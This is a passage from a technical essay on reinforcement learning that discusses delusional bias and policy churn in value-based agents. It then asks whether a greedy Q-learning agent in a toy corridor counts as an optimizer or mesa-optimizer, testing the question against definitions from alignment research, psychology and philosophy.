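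Lu and colleagues checked this by making the backup consistent. If the target for the move into state 3 uses the score for stopping there, which is 0, the weights settle near $-0.308$ and $0.282$. Continuing now has the higher score in state 4, 0.308 to 0.282, and the agent earns 0.5, even though the estimate for collecting the reward is still far below its true value of 2.

The faulty weights also imply a reward function. It assigns 0.279 to stopping in state 4 and −0.423 to moving from state 2 to state 3, though the true reward for both is 0. These values result from a compromise between incompatible updates, so it would be strange to call them the agent's goal.

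Delusional bias can show up in other ways. In another of the paper's examples, all rewards are zero and a weight of zero would be exactly right, yet the weight grows without limit. In a third, two updates keep undoing each other, so the weights cycle. In a fourth, an agent trained with $\gamma = 0$ earns more total undiscounted reward than one trained with $\gamma = 1$, because the far-sighted agent's values are based on a sequence of moves that its critic can't express. Double Q-learning doesn't help in that example, because the rewards and transitions are deterministic and so cause no chance errors.

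The bias can be severe in problems that look ordinary. Lu and colleagues placed an agent in a 4 × 4 grid with rewards in three corners and gave the critic four random features per state and action. The standard methods produced a policy worth zero in 9 of 10 trials, although the same features could support near-optimal behaviour. In a 5 × 5 grid with five features, the methods failed in all 10 trials. To fix this, Lu and colleagues store the set of policies that would justify each value and discard the value once no policy available to the agent fits. This provably finds the best policy the critic can express, but checking whether a policy fits is NP-hard for neural networks, so no known method can do it efficiently in general.

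It is less clear how much this matters for large networks. No network of fixed size can express every combination of choices, but a large one misses far fewer of those that matter. Su, Ooi and colleagues (2020), in *ConQUR*, looked for the bias in DQNs trained on Atari games. They froze each network except for its last layer and retrained that layer with a penalty on scores that contradicted the choices behind earlier targets. Their method also tracked 16 candidate networks at once, so they compared it with a baseline that did the same without the penalty. Their method beat the baseline by at least 10% in 16 of 59 games and by 1 to 10% in 19. It performed about the same in 16 games and was worse by more than 1% in 8.

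Su and colleagues take the gains as evidence that delusion occurs in practice. The evidence is indirect, since this kind of penalty might also stabilize training for other reasons, but the frozen layers rule out better features as the explanation.

### Policy churn

While a network is still learning, the greedy policy can also change from one update to the next. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), Schaul, Barreto and colleagues measured how often the highest-scoring action in a state changes after a single update, which typically uses only 32 transitions. In DQN-type agents on Atari games, it changed in about 10% of states. Over the ten million updates of a full training run, that adds up to about a million changes per state. They also asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change of this size would take, and the median answer was 1,000.

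Churn also continues after learning has stopped improving the agent's play. Late in training on Pong, when the agent's play was arguably optimal, about 5% of greedy actions still changed with each update, and most of these changes can't have been improvements.

Schaul and colleagues tested several explanations:

| Suspected cause | Test | Effect on churn |
|---|---|---|
| Several actions do the same thing | offer all 18 joystick positions in every game | little change |
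| Small action gaps | use Advantage Learning, which lowers the values of inferior actions | substantial drop |
| The data keep changing | continue training on data from a fixed policy | little change |
| The targets keep moving | train on observed returns instead of bootstrapped targets | little change |
| The network is deep | replace deep learning with a linear function | dramatic drop |

They conclude that churn requires both a deep network, in which a weight change alters the scores in every state, and noisy updates, which make those changes erratic. When the gaps between action scores are small, even small changes can alter which action is chosen. The result for Advantage Learning fits this account, because the same disturbance reverses fewer rankings when the gaps are wider.

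The toy game Catch, in which a paddle has to meet a falling ball, shows how an agent can play well despite so much churn. After the agent had learned to win, the changes were concentrated in states where the available moves were equally good, such as when the ball was still high up. Changes became increasingly rare in states where the choice mattered.

Churn can help an agent explore, because a greedy policy that keeps changing tries different actions even without random ones. Schaul and colleagues found that switching the random actions off often did no harm. When they also made the agent act with a copy of the network that was refreshed only every 7,500 updates, which removes much of the churn from its behaviour, performance collapsed in most games. Refreshing the copy more often than about every 1,000 updates recovered most of the benefit, so much less churn than training produces is enough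 for exploration.

That helps explain why reducing churn can improve learning. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, describe a cycle in which an update shifts the values of states outside the batch, the shifted values change the greedy actions, and both distort the next update. They add a penalty for changing the network's outputs on a second batch of states that the update is not meant to affect. On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, the penalty reduced churn in a Double DQN agent and led to higher scores and faster learning, most clearly in Asterix and Seaquest.

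Churn can also leave lasting errors. In *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026), a PPO agent in a grid of four connected rooms updated its policy on early, inaccurate values. The critic overestimated the value of rarely visited regions, and the policy there deteriorated. The agent then learned to avoid those regions, so it never gathered the data needed to correct the values. Waiting for the values to settle before changing the policy prevented this.

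All of this concerns agents that are still learning. Once training stops, the greedy policy is fixed, and the agent makes the same choice every time it returns to a state, apart from exact ties. That choice may depend on when training stopped. Two copies saved one update apart could disagree in a tenth of all states, mostly where the choice hardly matters. Where it does matter, as in the corridor, the saved copy can keep a poor choice that the next update would have reversed, and the agent repeats it whenever it returns to that state.

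## Does the greedy agent count as an optimizer?

The corridor agent takes the action with the larger of two values in its table, whether this leads it to the exit, to a worthless wall or back and forth between two cells. Whether that makes it an optimizer depends on the definition. Some definitions concern only what happens inside a system, others only its effect on the world, and one concerns its history. The test case for each is the agent with a fully trained, frozen table for the original corridor.

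### The 2019 definition, clause by clause

Hubinger and colleagues require a search space, a search through it, and an explicitly represented objective function that scores the candidates.

The corridor agent has a search space. Under the paper's definition, a search space can consist of possible outputs, and in B the agent's possible outputs are left and right. The definition sets no minimum number of candidates, so two are enough.

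Whether the agent searches is less clear. It scores every candidate and always finds the one with the highest score, which many search algorithms can't guarantee. But it never constructs a candidate or decides where to look next, so it searches only if "search" covers any procedure that goes through the options and returns the highest-scoring one.

If the objective is $Q$, it is explicit, because someone can read the table, change an entry and watch the behaviour change. Neither the reward of 1 for entering E nor any description of E is stored anywhere. A literal reading of the definition therefore makes the agent an optimizer whose objective is $Q$.

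### A classifier takes a maximum too

Some systems that the paper generally excludes, such as image classifiers, also count as optimizers under the literal reading. AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, assigns a probability to each of 1,000 categories and labels an image with the most probable one. Its search space is the list of categories, it compares all of them, and the probabilities are explicit scores.

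The amount of selection doesn't separate the two cases either. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) suggests that a process that finds one solution among $2^N$ candidates does $N$ bits of optimization. By this measure, AlexNet does about 10 bits per image, an Atari agent with 18 joystick positions does about 4 per move, and the corridor agent does 1.

Nor does the mathematics. Suppose someone sets up image labelling as a reinforcement learning task in which the state is an image, the action is a label, a correct label earns 1, and the episode then ends. Nothing follows the action, so

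$$Q^*(\text{image}, \text{label}) = P(\text{label} \mid \text{image})$$

A perfect classifier and a perfect greedy agent would hold the same numbers and give the same answers.

The agent and the classifier differ when more moves follow the current one. The 0.9 for moving right in C reflects a reward two moves away, which the agent can collect only if it also makes the next move correctly, whereas a classifier's score for "panda" depends only on the current image.

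A reply in the online discussion *Two senses of “optimizer”* defines an agent as an optimizer that searches over what its own action should be. This definition includes the greedy agent, and it excludes the classifier if a label is not an action. But it doesn't specify which outputs are actions.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin compares AlexNet with DQN in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) and notes that both produce their outputs by maximizing over estimates. AlexNet is given the correct label for each training image, and its output doesn't affect which image comes next. DQN is never given the correct value of its move. It observes only the change in the game score and the next screen, which depends on the move, and its updates credit moves that lead to later rewards. Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value, and he counts a system as an agent if it learned to select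 its outputs through a process with this sensitivity.

This separates the two cases by how they learned, but AlexNet and a frozen DQN do the same kind of thing while they run. Butlin acknowledges this when he says that accounts of action that look for reasoning "in the moment" struggle to tell AlexNet from DQN, because neither does much reasoning about which output to produce.

If the paper is right to exclude classifiers, taking a maximum over a short list of scores can't be enough to make a system an optimizer. Whatever makes a DQN different must come from the critic or its training. A reader could instead count classifiers as optimizers, but the term would then cover nearly every network with a list of outputs, including a chess network that simply plays its most probable move.

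### A maximum that programmers wrote

Even if the greedy agent is an optimizer, it may not be a mesa-optimizer, because a mesa-optimizer has to be produced by training. In a DQN, training finds the critic's weights, but a programmer wrote the step that picks the action with the highest estimated value.

Whether the greedy agent counts as an optimizer therefore depends on what we include in the model. The network alone takes a screen and outputs a value for each action, without selecting one. The network and the maximum together select an action, but training did not produce the maximum. Hubinger and colleagues describe TreeQN, which has a built-in tree search, as an optimizer by design. That description also fits the greedy agent, although its objective, the value function, is learned.

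This mixture affects the two dangers that the paper describes. One is that a system might optimize when nobody intended it to. The maximum in a greedy agent can't cause this, because somebody put it there deliberately, although the critic could still learn a search of its own. The other danger is that the learned objective might differ from the one used in training, which applies fully to greedy agents because nobody wrote $Q$. The corridor table with the propagated error is an example.

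In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger explained why the definition concerns internal structure. Researchers want to estimate how likely a training process is to produce an optimizer, which is difficult if they don't know what an optimizer looks like. He also expects training to find search fairly often, because search is relatively simple and generalizes well. Every trained DQN takes a maximum over actions, so the estimate is trivial for that step, and his question remains open only for the inside of the critic.

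### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski argues that people use the word "optimizer" for two different things. A selection process can try any candidate, gets direct feedback on each, and only its final choice matters. Demski's example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that proposes solutions and improves them over many rounds. A control process, such as the targeting system of a heat-seeking missile, can follow only one path, so every decision counts and affects what the system can do next. He notes that the 2019 definition covers selection and excludes control.

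Each choice the greedy agent makes is a small act of selection. Demski's most basic example of selection is a filter, which accepts some candidates and rejects others. He considers a filter's power limited because it has only one iteration. He also describes an extreme in which evaluating options takes so little computation that a process can check them all and output the best one directly. A greedy agent with a list of action values is at that extreme, and like the filter, it makes only one pass.

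Reaching E is control because the agent in A can't try out several paths and keep the best, and each move determines which row of the table it will use next. Demski counts a problem as control even when a choice doesn't change the later options. He classifies the multi-armed bandit, where a player repeatedly picks one of several slot machines with fixed odds, as a control problem because the player actually receives each payoff.

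Chess programs combine control and search, since they have to play one game well and choose each move by searching. Demski describes search inside a controller as the best known way to build powerful controllers. The greedy agent has the same structure, but its inner step is much smaller. A chess engine searches to find out which move is good, whereas the greedy agent only picks the action that its learned values already rank highest.

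Selection and control also need different measures of success, because a selector does well if it picks options that its own model rates highly, while a controller does well if it achieves its goals in the real environment. In the corridor with a wall between C and D, the frozen agent chooses the action valued at 0.9 over the one valued at 0.729 at every step. It selects perfectly but fails at control because it never reaches E. Demski compares confusing these two measures to mistaking a map for the territory.

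Measuring how much a controller optimizes is also harder, because an observer has to choose the alternatives and a baseline. From A, one four-move sequence in 16 reaches E, so reaching E in four moves counts as 4 bits of optimization. But if the outcome is reaching E at all, the agent scores 0 bits, because an agent that picks moves by coin toss also gets there eventually, after 20 moves on average.

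Demski ranks several things by how much they resemble agents, from bottle caps through thermostats and plants to guided missiles and chess programs. The greedy agent is hard to place in this order because it evaluates its options explicitly, as a chess program does, but, like a plant, has no part that represents its target.

One of the 2019 paper's authors replied that selection and control may be two ways to analyse a system rather than two kinds of system. On this view, the mesa-objective belongs to the selection analysis and the behavioural objective to the control analysis. This fits the greedy agent well, since it maximizes $Q$ when analysed as a selector and reaches E when analysed as a controller.

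### Whether search brings a coherent objective

The 2019 definition reflects a worry about systems that push steadily towards some coherent but unsafe outcome. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to expect this. In a footnote, they call the assumption reasonable but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives.

A literal search is not sufficient for optimization. With the entry for left in B overwritten, the greedy agent still finds the maximum at every step, but it shuttles between A and B forever. In the lava gridworld tests, the DQN-based agent kept choosing by its estimates when the bridge moved, and its behaviour became erratic. Search isn't necessary either, at least in the corridor, where a one-line program that always outputs "right" reaches the exit from every cell.

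Someone who expects search to matter could object that the corridor is far too easy. In the discussion under Demski's post, one participant expects simple rules to suffice for tasks with simple policies, and search to become more necessary as tasks get harder. The same participant concedes that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which play StarCraft II and Dota 2, do well without explicit search, and that it is unclear whether they search internally. It is also unclear whether the chess networks that play at a high standard in a single pass look ahead internally.

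The author who replied to Demski also gave the intuition behind the paper's focus on selection. A selector given a very different input will still pick an output that scores well on its objective, whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working altogether. He had low confidence in this argument and said that a purely behavioural distinction would be better, but he and his coauthors had not been able to find one.

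The intuition is true of greedy agents but gives little reassurance. A greedy agent selects the action with the highest $Q$ for any input, but if training never shaped $Q$ for that kind of input, the action may be no better than a random one. The argument requires an objective that still describes a single outcome in unfamiliar situations, and choosing the action with the highest $Q$ doesn't provide one.

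The definition may also be too narrow. The post *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* objects that most human optimization is implicit, so humans would not meet the definition, even though they are supposed to be the prime example of a mesa-optimizer. Because the definition excludes humans and, read literally, includes AlexNet, it needs a better account of search.

### Stricter ideas of search

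NicholasKees and janus look at algorithms that most people would agree are searching, such as Monte Carlo tree search. Broadly, these algorithms generate candidate solutions, evaluate them and use the results to refine the set. A DQN does only the evaluation step, because its candidates are the network's fixed outputs and it chooses one after a single round. The robot-grasping system QT-Opt does all three steps, using two rounds of sampling.

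This gives a clearer verdict, but it separates agents that seem alike. QT-Opt's agent and a DQN both take the action with the highest $Q$ they can find, and QT-Opt needs a search only because its actions are continuous. The earlier example's critic, $Q(s,a) = 1 - (a-0.5)^2$, has its maximum at $a = 0.5$. An agent can approach it by gradient steps, or it can set the derivative $-2(a-0.5)$ to zero and solve for $a$. Both methods lead to the same action, though only the first refines a candidate. A commenter on Demski's post makes the general point with a program that minimizes convex functions by solving for zero gradient. The commenter considers it an optimizer even though it doesn't iterate.

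A more demanding idea is general-purpose search, which can find solutions to many different problems. NicholasKees and janus consider this the most worrying kind of internal optimization and the one most worth studying. They expect such a system to simplify a new problem while working on it, for example by looking for constraints that any solution must satisfy. In planning a long trip, one such constraint might be getting to an airport, which nearly every plan involves whatever the destination.

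The greedy agent does nothing like this. It can take the maximum of any list of numbers, but something else has to solve the problem and put the solution into the list. The critic contains the solution to one problem and no separate knowledge of the corridor that could help solve another.

Other researchers distinguish a system's internal workings from its outward effects. NicholasKees and janus quote Alex Flint's definition of an optimizing system as a physical process in which part of the world predictably moves towards a small set of target configurations from a wide range of starting points (the basin), despite disturbances. The corridor and the greedy agent together meet this definition, with E as the target and every cell in the basin. If someone carries the agent from D back to A, it walks to E again.

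Overwriting the entry for left in B shrinks the basin to C and D but leaves the faulty agent's internal procedure unchanged. Flint's definition therefore distinguishes the two agents, unlike the literal 2019 definition. But if one action in ten is random, the faulty agent also reaches E eventually, so it too would qualify unless "predictably" implies a time limit.

One commenter on Demski's post suggests that internal optimization is a special case of external optimization. Another objects that a search takes place within a model of the world, so a system with a wrong model may fail to optimize anything outside itself. The agent pushing against the new wall supports this objection, if comparing two $Q$ values counts as a search.

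### When the outcome loses its worth

Psychologists have a test for goal-directed behaviour that doesn't depend on the meaning of "search". *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) defines behaviour as goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of what an action leads to and the individual wants that outcome at the moment of choice. A habit is behaviour that past reward has reinforced and that persists whatever the outcome is worth now.

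The review *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Adams that distinguishes them. Animals learned to press a lever for a reward, and the experimenters then made them averse to the reward by pairing it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. When the animals returned to the lever, they received no rewards, so they couldn't learn anything new about the consequences of pressing. Animals with moderate training now pressed less, but those with extensive training kept pressing. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* reports that this persistence after extensive training has been replicated many times in animals and humans.

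The corridor version is easy to run. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates devaluation by changing the reward from 1 to −1, and the same change works at E. These are the results for three agents that have the original values and receive no further training:

| Agent | What it knows about the change | What it does from A |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, with the $Q$ table | nothing, since the table has no entry for E's worth | walks to E and gets −1 |
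| One-ply search with state values | its model gives −1 for entering E | walks to D, then moves between C and D forever |
| Full planner without stored values | its model gives −1 for entering E | never enters E |

The change affects the one-ply agent's choice only when E is one move away. In D, moving right scores −1 and moving left scores $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, so the agent turns back. In C, moving right still scores 0.9 because the stored value of D hasn't changed. Sensitivity to the outcome is therefore a matter of degree and increases with search depth.

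A greedy agent that keeps learning does respond, but only after it gets a worse outcome than it predicted. With a learning rate of 0.5, one visit to E lowers the value of moving right in D from 1 to 0. On its next run from A, the agent still walks to D before turning back.

Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), explain habits in these terms. They call storing long-run value in a single number "caching" and note that cached values are "divorced from the outcomes themselves". An animal that acts on a cached value will keep acting after the outcome has lost its worth, while one that works out the consequences step by step, which they call tree search, will stop. Other work, such as *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, also links model-free learning to habit, and traces the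 psychological distinction to Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine.

Caching alone can't explain the rats' behavior, because it would make moderately trained animals insensitive to devaluation too. Daw and colleagues therefore propose that the brain has both systems and relies on whichever gives more certain estimates. Tree search makes better use of limited experience, so it dominates early. Each further step of search adds errors, so with long training, caching takes over for actions far from the reward. Lesion studies support the idea of two separate systems. Rats with damage to one part of the striatum, deep in the brain, remain sensitive to devaluation even after long training. Damage to part of the prefrontal cortex removes that sensitivity even after moderate training.

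The greedy agent also fails two related tests that Dolan and Dayan describe. In one, food becomes equally available with and without pressing the lever, and goal-directed animals press less. The frozen corridor agent would keep walking right even if its reward arrived wherever it stood. In the other, rats that have explored a maze with no food in it find their way faster once food appears. If the corridor agent explores with no reward at E, every target is zero and its table stays at zero, so it learns nothing about where the moves lead.

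However, a critic can pass the devaluation test without foresight. Suppose the state includes a light that shows whether the reward at E is currently 1 or −1, and the agent trains with both settings. The table now has 16 entries, and the agent stops going to E as soon as the light shows −1, because it has memorized both cases. The test distinguishes the mechanisms only when training didn't cover the change, and with a network that generalizes, it can be hard to know which changes training covered.

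Some people also doubt that "goal-directed" should mean "model-based". The post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* compares two tic-tac-toe players, one that computes its best move from the rules and one that looks it up in a giant table. They play identically, but only the first seems goal-directed. One reply is that strong model-free systems, such as OpenAI Five, still seem fairly goal-directed, and that behaviour lies on a smooth spectrum from habitual to goal-directed. The results for the one-ply agent fit a spectrum better than a sharp boundary.

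### Agency through history

On Butlin's account, by contrast, the frozen corridor agent does count as an agent with a goal, because it learned to move right from the consequences of doing so. It keeps this status after training stops, since its outputs still result from that learning. The failed devaluation test is no objection, because Butlin says his notion of a goal is not the psychologists' distinction between goal-directed behaviour and habit.

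His examples show how much a system's history matters. A system that learns by supervised training to copy a reinforcement learner's moves is not an agent, even though it behaves the same way. The chess network that learned Stockfish's estimates for every move probably isn't one either. It picks the highest-scoring move, as a DQN does, but only Stockfish's search was sensitive to what the moves led to. A program that computes a policy from a model supplied by its programmers is not an agent either, because it hasn't learned anything. A system that uses the eight numbers in the corridor table would therefore be an agent if Q-learning produced them, but not if somebody typed them in.

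Butlin accepts this kind of consequence. He compares learning with natural selection, which gives a heart the function of pumping blood because hearts that pumped blood helped their owners reproduce. Reinforcement learning preserves the behaviour that brings more reward over a whole episode, so the system as a whole has a standard by which its behaviour succeeds or fails. That standard explains why it makes sense to call the agent at the wall a failure. It doesn't help predict what a frozen agent will do, because two systems with identical tables behave identically, whatever their history.

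Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that search forward with a model can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. The corridor agent has only minimal agency. According to *Agency as a functional kind* (2026), the essential property of any agent is the ability to form counterfactual models of the outcomes of its own actions. A $Q$ table partly qualifies because it contains an estimate for the action the agent doesn't take, but that estimate is a single number and doesn't represent the outcome.

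### Swapping the critic

A practical way to compare the criteria is to change the critic and see what the agent does. If someone replaces the corridor table with its mirror image, which has the high values at A, the agent walks to A from every cell. A trained actor that had moved the same way as the greedy agent before the swap would keep moving as before, because it doesn't use its critic when acting. The swap therefore shows that $Q$ steers the greedy agent, which is good evidence that the agent's objective is literally "explicitly represented", as the 2019 definition requires.

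But swapping the critic replaces nearly the whole agent. New weights would likewise make AlexNet label dog breeds instead. NicholasKees and janus suggest a more informative property, retargetability, meaning that the target is a separate input to the search and can change while the rest stays the same. Redirecting a planner from E to A requires changing the reward in its model, whereas redirecting the greedy agent requires reversing the order of the two entries in all four rows, or in a thousand rows if the corridor has a thousand cells.

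Some critics take the goal as an extra input, such as a position to reach in a maze. Changing that input redirects the agent immediately, but the agent still isn't searching. In the corridor it would need eight stored numbers for each goal, and it could handle only goals that its training covered or its network generalized to.

A greedy agent can follow a route that no recorded run took. If one run goes from A to C and another from C to E, Q-learning finds the route from A to E during training, when its backups combine the two runs, and the greedy agent then follows it. If a door from A to E is added after the table is frozen, the agent won't use it, and it can't compare the old route with the new one.

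The same limit appears when the dynamics change. The review *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* notes that model-based methods outperform model-free ones when rapid changes in the environment invalidate what the learner knows. With the wall between C and D, a planner needs one correction to its model, while the $Q$ agent has to relearn its values by moving around.

As the table shows, the corridor agent fails general-purpose search and the devaluation test, the two criteria that would imply flexibility. The criteria it meets imply little about how it will cope with change.

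| Criterion | Does the corridor agent meet it? | Does a new critic or target redirect a system that meets it? | Can such a system find new routes after training? | Can it adapt to new dynamics without relearning its values? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 definition, read literally | yes, with $Q$ as its objective | yes | not necessarily | not necessarily |
| Selection in one pass (Demski) | yes | yes | only if its scores already favour them | no |
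| Control, or an optimizing system (Demski, Flint) | yes, in the original corridor | not necessarily, since a trained actor qualifies | not necessarily | only to disturbances it already corrects |
| Generate, evaluate and refine | no, though QT-Opt's agent does | yes | only with a model | only with a model |
| General-purpose search | no | yes, by changing the target alone | yes | yes, once it knows of the change |
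| Goal-directed by the devaluation test | no | yes, by changing what the outcome is worth | yes, if its model includes them | yes, once its model includes the change |
| Instrumental learning history (Butlin) | yes | no implication | no implication | no implication |
| What the frozen corridor agent does | | goes wherever the new table leads | ignores a new door | pushes against a new wall |
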